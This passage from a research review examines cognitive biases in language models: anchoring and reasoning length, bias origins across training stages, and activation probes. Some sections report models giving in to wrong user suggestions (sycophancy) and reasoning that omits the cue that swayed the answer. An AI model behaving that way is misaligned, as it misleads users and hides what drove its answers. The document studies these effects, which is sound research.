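Claude stayed within the limit, but its reasoning was always far shorter than the larger limits allowed. For GPT-5.1, the service converted the limit into a general level of effort, and all three limits produced almost the same amount of reasoning. GPT-5.1 wrote just two more tokens when the limit was eight times as high, so a researcher who looked only at the requested limits might wrongly conclude that eight times as much reasoning had no effect. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79 per cent of its calls and Qwen3 in 52 per cent.

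Kraishan related bias to the number of reasoning tokens each model actually used, and found no reliable fall in bias with longer reasoning in any model. In Claude, the estimated magnitude of bias rose by about 0.003 with each doubling of reasoning length, or about 0.03 from no reasoning to roughly 800 tokens, but this rise was not significant. In GPT-5.1, the increase was significant in one of two tests, but the length of its reasoning hardly varied once reasoning was switched on, so this is mostly a comparison between some reasoning and none.

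The signed scores of Claude and GPT-5.1 became more negative with more reasoning. Kraishan interprets this as movement away from the human direction. However, the comparison with Malberg and colleagues suggests that his formula reverses the sign of most biases. If so, the scores could instead show movement towards the human pattern.

The experiment covers only fairly short reasoning, with the highest average for any item at about 3,400 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 also largely determined their own reasoning length, so the experiment had little control over it. A better test would use a model that follows the requested length and questions that require more reasoning.

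### Why other studies found a benefit

On SynAnchors, the two reasoning models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, were anchored least. Huang, Bie and colleagues see this as evidence that reasoning reduces anchoring, but they compared different models, and most of the others were much smaller. GPT-4o, a large model without reasoning, was anchored on only about two more questions in a hundred than DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also sampled Qwen3-235B only 30 times instead of 100 on the comparison questions, which made a shift less likely to reach significance and count as anchoring.

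A difference between the tasks could also explain part of the conflict. Many SynAnchors questions are about a quantity that a model can work out without the anchor. For example, it can estimate how much water the world's avocado farms use in a year by multiplying the size of the harvest by the water needed per kilogram. Kraishan's anchoring items are about how much a manager should allocate to some purpose. They have no correct answer, so even careful reasoning may give the model little basis for choosing a number other than the anchor.

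Results for framing fit this explanation. As Kraishan notes, Knipper and colleagues found that QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 resisted framing better than other models but were no better on other biases. Reasoning can help on framing items that give both figures, such as the one about the two surgeons. Each of Kraishan's prompts gives only one figure, so the model has less information to reason from.

Dettki and colleagues found that reasoning helped on causal questions, whose structure a model can follow step by step. Irrelevant sentences in the prompt weakened explaining away in many models, and asking for step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. The language models' judgements also became more consistent, in that a simple causal model fitted to ten types of question predicted the answers to the eleventh more accurately.

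By contrast, reasoning did not remove position bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated how strongly an option's position influenced the choices of four small models. With step-by-step reasoning, the estimated effect rose in three of them, including from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. In the fourth, Qwen3 8B, it changed from 0.31 to −1.14, a stronger preference for the opposite position. Choices also generally became less random with reasoning, so some of the increase may reflect greater consistency rather than a stronger preference for one position.

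Reasoning may leave a bias in place because the written text omits what influenced the answer. Kraishan cites Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed that models can justify an answer without mentioning the cue that led to it. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models acknowledged such cues only in a minority of cases. Mentioning an anchor doesn't guarantee that the model corrects for it. Huang, Bie and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning explicitly mentioned the anchor more often on questions where the model was anchored than on those where it was not.

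## Do biases come from pretraining or from later training?

The origin of a bias affects how developers can try to fix it. If it comes from the examples used in instruction tuning, they can change those examples and repeat a stage of training that takes relatively little compute. If it comes from pretraining, every model built on the same base model may inherit it, and developers would have to change the pretraining text or train against the bias later. Researchers can look for the origin by comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version, but the comparison is hard to interpret because a base model may show no bias simply because it can't do the task.

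### Before and after instruction tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, gave the first evidence that instruction tuning can create or strengthen cognitive biases. The three biases they tested included belief bias and the decoy effect. For belief bias, they compared syllogisms about real things with syllogisms of the same form about invented ones, such as "zint" and "thade". The decoy effect occurs when adding a clearly worse version of an option leads someone to switch to that option. For example, a shopper who prefers a cheap phone to a better, more expensive one may switch to the more expensive phone when a third is added that costs even more and is no better.

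The certainty effect is the extra appeal of a sure outcome. In one control prompt, the model chooses between a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The treatment multiplies both probabilities by four, giving an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 or a sure $3,000. If *u* is the value someone places on a sum of money, and *u*(0) = 0, the larger prize is the better choice in the control when

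$$0.20\,u(4000) > 0.25\,u(3000)$$

Multiplying both sides by four gives the condition for the treatment, so a consistent chooser picks the same prize both times, but people tend to switch to the sure $3,000.

The bias score is the share of treatment answers that pick a target option minus the share of control answers that do. A positive score means the model's answers shift in the same direction as people's do.

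| Bias | GPT-3: base | GPT-3: instruction-tuned | GPT-3: also trained on human feedback | T5: base | T5: instruction-tuned | Mistral: base | Mistral: instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
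| Decoy for the cheaper product | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Decoy for the dearer product | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

The certainty and belief scores rose in all three families, although T5's rise in certainty was not significant. The decoy results are mixed. Even without a decoy, the tuned T5 model almost always chose the more expensive product, so adding a decoy could hardly make it do so more often.

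A score near zero in a base model is weak evidence that the bias is absent. Base GPT-3 almost always chose the last option in the decoy tests, whatever it was, so a decoy could hardly change its answers. Itzhak and colleagues also showed the models a few unrelated choices first, such as one between a white and a black shirt, to make the format clear. Base Mistral's certainty score then rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples. At least in Mistral, instruction tuning may have revealed a certainty effect that was already there. The other base models' scores stayed low, so unfamiliarity with the format may not explain their results.

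Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found that prompt format can produce misleading results in a similar way. They added hints towards a wrong option to multiple-choice questions, such as "I think the answer is B", and counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the suggested one. In chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, tuning seemed to make four of six models more suggestible. But four of the six base models rarely answered correctly in that format, so they had few correct answers to switch from. In plain text, which both base and tuned models can read, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four models that had shown it.

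They then trained a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no hints. After this training, the model followed hints in chat format at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Without any training, putting eight ordinary turns of dialogue before the question also made the base model follow hints more often, but by a smaller amount. Instruction tuning can therefore bring out a bias that its examples don't contain, apparently by teaching the model to answer in chat format.

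### Exchanging the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the influence of the base model, the instruction data and chance on a model's biases. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets. Tulu-2 consists mostly of conversations with an assistant, and Flan collects over 1,000 language tasks. Developers had previously tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan. The researchers finetuned with LoRA, which takes less compute than full finetuning and trains small added matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged.

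To measure the effect of chance, the researchers tuned each model on its usual dataset three times with different random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of the added matrices. They then measured 32 biases in each model: the 30 from Malberg and colleagues, the certainty effect, and belief bias on valid arguments.

The random seed affected the bias scores considerably. OLMo's three scores for status quo bias were −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27, so a researcher with only the third model would have reported the opposite bias. Its framing scores varied less, at 0.66, 0.32 and 0.60. Across all 32 biases, the standard deviation between seeds averaged about 0.10 for OLMo, nearly as large as the average size of its scores (0.11). Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed between 45 and 46 per cent. The average scores over three seeds correlated moderately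 with those of the developers' own tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

In the second step, which the researchers call cross-tuning, they also trained OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again with three seeds each. This made 12 models across the four combinations of base model and dataset. Models that share a dataset should have similar biases if the instruction data determines them, while models that share a base model should have similar biases if pretraining does.

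To compare whole patterns of bias, they treated each model's 32 scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space and grouped the points first by base model, then by dataset. The silhouette score measures how well such a grouping fits. For each model, it is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where *a* is the average distance to the other models in its group and *b* is the average distance to the models in the other group. The average over all models is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 when the groups overlap.

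Grouping by base model fitted best, with a score of 0.104, against 0.028 for grouping by dataset and 0.014 for random groups. Only the grouping by base model was significantly better than chance. An algorithm that looked for two groups without labels also scored 0.104. With a separate measurement for each scenario instead of one per bias, grouping by base model and grouping by dataset were both significantly better than chance, but the base model again fitted better (0.066 against 0.034).

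So the base model had more influence than the dataset, but even 0.104 is a low score. The average distance was 1.18 between models with the same base and 1.33 between models with different bases, only 12 per cent more. Two models with the same base could still differ greatly, partly because of the seed.

The results are clearer for belief bias on valid arguments. All six OLMo models scored negative, from −0.06 to −0.31, and all six T5 models scored positive, from 0.06 to 0.11, whichever dataset they were trained on. Yet both base models had scored close to zero. Itzhak and colleagues interpret such results as a latent bias that pretraining creates and tuning makes visible. But neither base model did much better than guessing on MMLU, so their near-zero scores may again mean only that they couldn't do the task.

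### What the exchange cannot exclude

"Pretraining" in this experiment covers every difference between OLMo and T5, including size, architecture, training method and training text, and any of these could produce the grouping. Training one architecture on two bodies of text would isolate the effect of the text, but it would cost much more.

The tuning method could also exaggerate the base model's influence, because LoRA may change a model less than full training does. The researchers also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. As a check, they examined six models that other teams had fully tuned from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are close in size and architecture. Grouping by base model again fitted better (0.096 against 0.014). However, six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the best-fitting grouping would match the base models by chance one time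 in ten.

Tulu-2 and Flan were not designed to remove biases, so their small influence doesn't show that a targeted dataset would fail. The experiment also did not include preference training.

### Later stages of training

Some developers publish the model after each stage of training, so researchers can see when a tendency grows. After instruction tuning, the next stage is often direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of responses to favour the one marked as better. A final stage of reinforcement learning may reward answers that a program confirms are correct.

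Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after that last stage of training. In 12 of 13 tests, a hint raised the probability of the suggested option more after the stage than before it, and 11 of these increases were significant. Suggestibility also depends on the training recipe, since Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B was less suggestible than Tulu-3, which another group had built from the same base model. Pretraining may therefore create the tendency to follow hints, while later training greatly changes its strength.

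Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, examined the same stages of OLMo 3 7B for a different tendency, which was to keep giving one answer when asked for an arbitrary choice, such as a random popular butterfly. They then put each question in 30 everyday scenarios, for instance by asking which butterfly should go on a birthday invitation. They called a preference "deep" if it persisted in these scenarios and "shallow" if it did not.

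Deep preferences appeared on 9.8 per cent of questions in the base model and 12.6 per cent after the final stage, while shallow preferences rose from 8.0 to 38.9 per cent. Strong preferences that survived rewording were also more likely to match the base model's preferred answer. A fixation on monarch butterflies is not a classic cognitive bias, but the method would suit those biases too. A framing effect that persists across many rewordings may be more likely to come from pretraining than one that depends on a single template.

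The study also tested whether deep preferences are harder to remove than shallow ones. Further training on varied answers lowered deep preferences by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3, and Vo and colleagues take this difference as evidence that deep preferences are harder to remove. But deep preferences started at 10.8 per cent and shallow ones at 25.0 per cent, so the training removed about two-fifths of each. An optimised system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) removed 15 per cent of the deep preferences and 23 per cent of the shallow ones. These results give some reason to prefer retraining to prompting for deep preferences, but they don't show that preferences from pretraining are harder to remove by retraining.

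### Confidence and the pull of an anchor

Later training can also affect a bias indirectly, by changing how strongly a model favours its first answer. Owusu and Feldman (2026) studied this with questions that ask for a numerical estimate. According to a later paper, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026), they found that models could resist an anchor when they were confident but wrong, but that models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate.

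One reason may be the formula that turns scores into probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and an anchor adds 2 to the score of the less likely one. If the more likely answer led by 1, its probability falls from 73 to 27 per cent, but if it led by 4, its probability falls only from 98 to 88 per cent. The calculation is the same whether that answer is right or wrong.

On this account, a stage of training that makes a model more confident could reduce anchoring without changing how the model handles the anchor. Resistance to anchoring would then be a poor sign of good judgement, because a model that is too confident in a wrong estimate would also disregard a useful number. A test could distinguish good judgement from overconfidence by including informative numbers as well as random ones.

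Confidence may not protect against every kind of prompt, however. In the experiments with hints, Gupta and colleagues found that models were somewhat less likely to give up answers they had been confident about. But raising confidence by altering the activations did not reliably make models less suggestible, and the final stage of reinforcement learning made them more suggestible without reliably lowering their confidence. Confidence may therefore partly reflect something else that protects an answer, such as how well the model knows the subject.

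### Can preference training push a bias past zero?

Kraishan interprets the negative scores as overcorrection but does not claim to have demonstrated it. If people who rate answers reward those that sound rational, training might first weaken a human-like bias and then reverse it. But his experiment included no base models, and the direction of several of his scores is in doubt.

Other results don't clearly support the hypothesis. In the developers' version of OLMo, instruction tuning alone moved belief bias on valid arguments from 0.04 to −0.32, so a negative score can occur without preference training. For framing, the developers' instruction-tuned OLMo and T5 models scored 0.35 and 0.44, close to the average of 0.41 that Malberg and colleagues found for 20 models, many of which had also undergone preference training. Preference training does not seem to have reversed the framing effect,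 at least in that generation of models.

A broader comparison indirectly supports part of the idea. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well 120 pairs of models predict human decisions. Each pair had a base model and a version with later training. In games with several rounds, where people retaliate and return favours, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. It still predicted better about five times as often as the other version when both received the same format, so format doesn't explain the result. In single-round games, the versions with later training predicted people better, and their predictions were closer to the game-theoretic solution.

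Those versions also predicted people's choices between lotteries better, winning 2.2 comparisons for every one they lost. This fits poorly with a reversal of human attitudes to risk, although it doesn't rule one out. The comparison used correlations, which would stay high if a model favoured the riskier lottery by the same extra amount in every problem. Also, a shift towards the rational answer is a reversal only if the model goes past that answer.

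A direct test would measure the same bias after every training stage, using many items, signed scores and a format that the base model can handle. If preference training overcorrects the bias, the score should be positive before that stage and negative after it. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports a similar test of a bias towards harmless options in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo models. In the plain-text test, the bias did not change during instruction tuning, rose sharply at the DPO stage and then stayed level. A related reasoning model went through the same stages without acquiring the bias. The first model's preference data compared chat responses, while the second's compared strong and weak reasoning, so the content of the preferences seems to matter more than the DPO stage. Training otherwise identical models on different preference data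 would test this properly.

The test items must also distinguish overcorrection from good reasoning. In the loss-aversion test, the gamble has the higher average payoff only if the possible win is more than three times the sure amount. If the sure amount is $100, a model that has learned to maximise the average payoff should take the gamble when the possible win is $400 and refuse it when the possible win is $200. A model that has overcorrected for loss aversion might take both gambles. Framing is simpler to test, because no rule of rational choice favours a reversed framing effect over no effect.

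## Can a bias be read from a model's activations?

Comparing stages of training can show when a bias appears, but not what it corresponds to inside the model. With an open model, researchers can record the activations for prompts with and without a trigger and train a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier usually succeeds, but this is weak evidence that the activations reveal a bias. If a prompt mentions a slot machine that stopped on 114, the activations will contain some information about 114 even when the number doesn't affect the answer. Activations reveal a bias only if they can also be used to predict whether the answer will shift.

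### Four claims about a feature

Here, a feature is a quantity that researchers can compute from the activations, such as how far they extend in a certain direction. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, distinguish four progressively stronger claims about a feature and the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

| Claim | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature's value differs between inputs that show the behaviour and inputs that don't | Look for the same difference in new inputs |
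| Control | Changing the feature changes the behaviour | Set the feature to a known value and compare that value with its natural range |
| Sufficiency | The feature's natural values are enough to reproduce the behaviour | Installation |
| Use | The model's own computation depends on the feature | Removal or downstream rescue |

Installation copies the feature's value from an input that shows the behaviour into a matched input that doesn't. Suppose a model's average estimate is 20 without an anchor and 80 with one, a natural contrast of 60 points. If installing the feature's value from the anchored run raises the unanchored estimate from 20 to 26, it reproduces 6 of the 60 points:

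$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)}{Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)} = \frac{26 - 20}{80 - 20} = 0.1$$

Here $Y(c, Z)$ is the average answer to prompt *c* when the feature has the value *Z*. The subscript 1 marks the anchored prompt and the feature's value on that prompt, and 0 marks the same for the unanchored prompt.

Removal copies the value in the opposite direction, from the unanchored run into the anchored run. If this lowers the anchored estimate from 80 to 50, it removes 30 of the 60 points of the anchoring effect, or 0.5.

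In downstream rescue, researchers make a change in an early layer that alters both the feature and the behaviour, then restore the feature's natural value in a later layer. Suppose the early change lowers the anchored estimate from 80 to 40, and restoring the feature brings it back to 50. The rescue has reversed 10 of the 40 points, or 0.25 of the change.

Che and Li use the larger of the removal and rescue fractions to measure how strongly the model uses a feature, because either test can miss a feature the model relies on. For example, if two components carry the same information, removing one may change nothing, but restoring one after removing both may bring the behaviour back.

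### A feature that steers but explains little

Che and Li applied these tests to a feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Ferrando and colleagues (2025) had found the feature with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The feature responds to names the model doesn't know, and Ferrando and colleagues had linked it to the model's tendency not to answer questions about them.

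The feature distinguished unknown from known names with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.745. AUC is the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. Steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, raised the share of unanswered questions from 33 to 79 per cent.

But the steering had pushed the feature to about 118, while its highest natural value in a test of 400 questions was 31.7. Che and Li then changed the feature at only one token. Setting it to 15.5, a high but natural value, raised the share of unanswered questions from 37.0 to 38.5 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Setting it to 117.8 raised the share to 49 per cent.

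Installation gave a similar result. In 148 matched pairs of questions, the model left 41 more questions unanswered when the name was unknown. Installing the feature's natural value reproduced 0.12 of that difference, about five questions, and removal eliminated 0.07, about three. Neither figure differs reliably from zero. With so few questions, the true effect could be somewhat larger, and Che and Li did not run the rescue test on this feature. Even so, the result differs sharply from the steering result. Their explanation is that a very large edit can change behaviour through parts of the model that the feature's ordinary variation never affects.

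The same tests can also give strong positive results. In another small model, Pythia-70M, a set of 147 features tracks whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Installing their values reproduced 95% of the model's preference for the matching verb, removing them eliminated 95%, and rescue reversed 88% of the effect of an earlier edit.

### Probes and mean differences

Studies of bias mostly use two simpler tools. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability:

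$$p(\text{biased} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The vector **h** holds the activations at one layer and token. Training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b* to make the labels of the training examples as probable as possible. Since **h** has thousands of numbers, often more than there are training examples, a probe can fit even random labels, so it should be judged only by its accuracy on new examples.

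A mean-difference direction needs no training. It is the average activation in one group minus the average in the other:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{h}_i^{\text{biased}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{h}_i^{\text{control}}$$

A probe and the mean difference can pick out different directions in the same data. Suppose each prompt's activations were just two numbers. The first is 2 higher on average in the biased group but varies by about 10 from prompt to prompt, while the second is 1 higher and hardly varies. The mean difference is (2, 1), which points mostly along the first number. A probe would put almost all its weight on the second, because it separates the groups better. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the mean-difference direction is good for steering.

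Che and Li tested mean-difference directions for unknown names in two models. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing the direction reproduced 0.89 of the contrast, but removing it eliminated only 0.07 and rescue reversed 0.26. In Gemma, installing the direction reproduced only 0.27 and rescue reversed 0.09, but removing it eliminated 0.61. So a direction can be nearly sufficient to produce the contrast in a model that makes little use of it, and a direction built the same way can show the opposite pattern in another model.

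### CogBias: probes that detected an instruction

Huang and colleagues probed Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B for the four families of bias in CogBias. They used between 214 and 3,000 pairs of prompts per family and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt in all 80 layers. They trained the probes on 80 per cent of the pairs and tested them on the rest, so both prompts in a pair were always in the same set.

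The first probes reached 100 per cent accuracy at their best layer for every family in both models, and over 99 per cent on average across layers, but Huang and colleagues concluded that the probes had detected a debiasing instruction that appeared only in the control prompts. They noted that accuracy was already above 99 per cent at the earliest layer, where a model has done little processing of meaning, and that it was 100 per cent for all 30 judgement biases, despite their differences.

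Shuffling the labels 50 times and retraining the probes brought accuracy down to about 50 per cent. This rules out luck, but it can't reveal a confound, because the instruction does predict the unshuffled labels.

The second experiment used two prompts with guidance of equal length. In the judgement family, one version stated that earlier examples of similar situations are often a reliable guide to future performance, and that such heuristics usually give reasonable answers. The other stated that they are not a reliable guide, and that heuristics can lead to systematic errors. The same scenario and question followed in both.

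| Family | Llama: average over layers | Llama: best layer | Qwen: average over layers | Qwen: best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 99.8% | 100% (layer 40) | 99.8% | 100% (layer 40) |
| Information processing | 98.4% | 100% (layer 28) | 97.9% | 100% (layer 40) |
| Social | 93.8% | 98.6% (layer 2) | 93.9% | 100% (layer 79) |
| Response | 99.6% | 100% (layer 40) | 98.8% | 100% (layer 79) |

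The eight averages have a mean of 97.8 per cent. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models encode biases as linearly separable directions, and suggest that probes could detect a bias-prone state before it affects an answer. They argue that the probes can't simply be detecting an instruction, since both prompts contain guidance.

They also report that probes trained on one model and applied to the other were right 49.7 per cent of the time, which is chance, and infer that each model represents biases in its own way. But the detailed transfer results, which range from 45.6 to 55.3 per cent, come from the first set of probes, which had detected the instruction. The transfer would also probably have failed even if both models represented anchoring in the same way, because separately trained models have no common coordinate system. The hundredth number in Llama's residual stream has no particular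 relation to the hundredth in Qwen's. A fairer test would first use ordinary text to fit a translation between the two models' activations.

### What the redesigned probes detect

The redesign prevents a probe from succeeding by detecting whether guidance is present, but the probe can still detect the guidance's content. Guidance that heuristics lead to errors will produce different activations from guidance that they are reasonable, simply because the sentences are different.

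The labels record which guidance each prompt contained, not whether the answer was biased, as the models generated no answers in this experiment. Suppose a model gives biased answers to 20 per cent of prompts, whichever guidance they contain. A probe that identified the guidance perfectly would label every prompt endorsing the heuristic as biased, even though 80 per cent of those prompts would lead to unbiased answers. Its accuracy against the labels would be the same if the model were never biased.

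In the information-processing family, the guidance discusses vivid events that are easy to recall, but the benchmark measures a different bias, a preference for whichever response comes first.

The warning sign that Huang and colleagues identified in the first experiment also persists. Their judgement probes averaged 99.8 per cent accuracy over 80 layers. The shortfalls from 100 per cent add up to about 14 percentage points, so even if they were all in the first layer, its accuracy would still be about 86 per cent. Llama's social probe was most accurate at layer 2. Huang and colleagues report significantly higher accuracy in middle and late layers than in early ones, but in the judgement family the difference must have been small.

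As further evidence, the paper compares the directions found at different layers using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. It describes the similarity between distant layers as high in the first experiment, where it averages 0.18 for Llama and 0.14 for Qwen, and says that it drops below 0.3 in the second. These figures don't show a drop, because the first experiment's averages are already below 0.3.

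In a follow-up, the models wrote answers to 50 prompts per family while the redesigned probes scored each new token. The scores distinguished the two kinds of guidance with an AUC of 0.85 in Llama and 0.78 in Qwen for the judgement family, and 1.00 and 0.97 for the social family. For the response family, the AUC was 0.86 in Qwen but only 0.52 in Llama, although Llama's probes for that family had averaged 99.6 per cent at the end of the prompt. A probe that detects a difference when the model finishes reading may therefore miss it while the model writes. The follow-up again compared kinds of guidance, not biased and unbiased answers.

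By Che and Li's standard, the CogBias probes establish an association between the activations and the guidance. Two simple controls would help show whether the probes detect anything more. Researchers could test the probes on paraphrases absent from the training prompts, and train comparison probes on guidance that endorses or questions something irrelevant, such as weather forecasts. If the weather probes also reached 98 per cent, the original figure would not be evidence of anything specific to bias.

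### A better probe

Huang and colleagues decided against labelling prompts by the model's response because responses vary in content, which could confound the probe. This is a reasonable worry if the probe reads activations from the response. Activations from the end of the prompt avoid this problem because the model hasn't written anything yet.

The activations at a prompt token are the same each time a model processes the same prompt, so a probe trained on them can't predict which of 20 sampled answers to one anchored prompt will be biased, but it can predict what share will be. To train the probe, researchers would sample many answers to each item with and without the anchor, calculate how far the anchor moves the answers, and use that shift as the value to predict.

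A probe that compares biased and unbiased answers to the same prompt has to read activations after the answers have begun to diverge. Suppose a model reasons for a few sentences before it estimates a price. In 12 of 20 runs its final estimate is close to a high anchor, and in the other 8 it stays near the control average. The prompt is identical in all 20 runs, so only the reasoning written so far can separate the two groups in the text. The baseline should therefore be a classifier that sees only that reasoning. Some labels will be wrong, because a few of the 12 high estimates would have been high without the anchor.

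The probe would then have to work on new items, with different scenarios and numbers, and on biases it wasn't trained on. If a probe trained on anchoring also predicted framing effects, that would be evidence of a shared internal state. If it worked only on anchoring, it might have detected something specific to that bias, or just the presence of a large number. Researchers would still have to run the removal or rescue test to show that the model uses what the probe detects, because the probe alone shows only an association.

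### Studies that label the model's behaviour

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, come fairly close to this design. They gave three models with four to eight billion parameters multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an answer already placed in the model's own turn, or a tag marking one option as correct. They classed a response as motivated if the model switched to the suggested option when the hint was added. They excluded cases where the written reasoning mentioned the hint, and tested the probes on questions outside the training set.

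Before the model began to reason, non-linear probes distinguished motivated responses from the rest with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82, better than linear probes did. This is well above chance but far from perfect, which is more plausible for a prediction of behaviour than the near-perfect scores in CogBias. Among responses that gave the suggested answer, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the full reasoning. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

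A second experiment shows why the choice of label matters. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to identify which option the hint had suggested. At the end of the reasoning, the probes were more than 86 per cent accurate in Qwen and Gemma, and their accuracy remained high even when the final answer did not follow the hint. The activations therefore contained the hint whether or not it changed the answer, as with the 114 from the slot machine. In one test on Qwen, probe accuracy was 99 per cent at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to the chance level of 25 per cent in the middle, and rose to 95 per cent near the end.

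The probes for motivated responses could still depend on something other than the hint's influence. Gupta and colleagues found that models are somewhat more likely to change answers they are uncertain about, so a probe that detects uncertainty would partly predict switching. Comparing the probe with a prediction based only on the model's confidence without the hint would test this. Each label also comes from a single pair of answers at temperature 0, and some answers may have switched only because the prompt changed, whatever the hint suggested.

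Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, obtained labels by repeated sampling. Four reasoning models answered science questions after a conversation in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each sentence of the reasoning, Duszenko generated 20 continuations from just before it and 20 from just after it. If including the sentence lowered the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points, it counted as a sentence that committed the model to the user's suggestion. (Duszenko calls these sentences anchors, but they have nothing to do with anchoring bias.)

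Linear probes were 74 to 85 per cent accurate at distinguishing these sentences from ones that committed the model to the correct answer. In a related test, probes were 55 to 68 per cent accurate at the end of the prompt and 73 to 78 per cent accurate at the committing sentence. Duszenko takes this as evidence that the prompt doesn't settle the outcome and that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning. The 55 per cent figure supports this better than the 68 per cent figure, which is clearly above the chance level of 50.

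Duszenko also used a broader set of sentences with smaller effects to compare the probes with a classifier based only on the words of the reasoning.

| Model | Probe | Words only |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

The Llama model was the only one whose activations gave much more information than the text, and even that advantage needs a further check. Duszenko describes balancing the types of sentence across the training and test sets, but doesn't mention keeping all the sentences from one conversation in the same set. If sentences from one conversation were in both sets, the probe could have learned to recognise the conversation.

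The position of the probe also matters in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026). The study labels conversations by whether the model gave in to the user and balances average length between the two groups, which removes one easy cue. But it reads the activations at the end of the conversation, after the model has given in or held its ground, so the probe may only be detecting what the model has already written.

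In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), the researchers trained probes for several modes of sycophancy on prompts that assigned the model a persona. Because the persona's wording could have revealed the mode, they also tested the probes on scenarios without a persona. They first had to rescale the activations, because the persona prompt had shifted them all by a large constant amount. The probes transferred, best at layer 22 of Gemma-2-9B, so they did not depend only on the persona's wording. The CogBias researchers could run a similar test by applying their probes to prompts without guidance and, ideally, comparing the scores with the models' answers.

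### Belief bias and overlapping directions

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied belief bias by comparing the directions for validity and plausibility instead of looking for a single direction for the bias. They asked ten models whether syllogisms were valid and, separately, whether their conclusions were true. They then calculated a mean-difference direction for each concept from the model's own answers. The validity direction was the average activation before the model answered "valid" minus the average before it answered "invalid".

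One measure of belief bias is how much a model's accuracy depends on whether an argument's conclusion is believable. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B recognised 100 per cent of valid arguments with a believable conclusion but only 61 per cent of those with an unbelievable one. It rejected 98 per cent of invalid arguments with an unbelievable conclusion but only 67.5 per cent of those with a believable one. The two gaps, about 39 and 31 percentage points, average to a score of 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1.

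In the two models described in most detail, the directions for validity and truth had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64. Control directions for whether a request was harmless and whether one term was more general than another had similarities to the validity direction between −0.17 and 0.13. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, belief bias was stronger when the validity and truth directions were more similar (*p* = 0.017). The bias score was about 0.06 higher for each 0.1 increase in similarity.

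This links the activations to the size of a bias in the model's answers, which the CogBias probes don't do. But part of the similarity may come from the wording of the answers. Just before an answer, the late layers largely encode the next word, and "valid" is closer in meaning to "true" than to "harmless". A true-or-false task unrelated to the syllogisms, such as checking sums, would show how much similarity to expect from the wording alone.

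The overlap also can't fully explain the bias. Step-by-step reasoning significantly lowered the bias across the models, and reduced Qwen2.5-32B's score from 0.35 to 0.10, but it did not significantly change the similarity between the two directions. Something else must determine how much the overlap affects the final answer.

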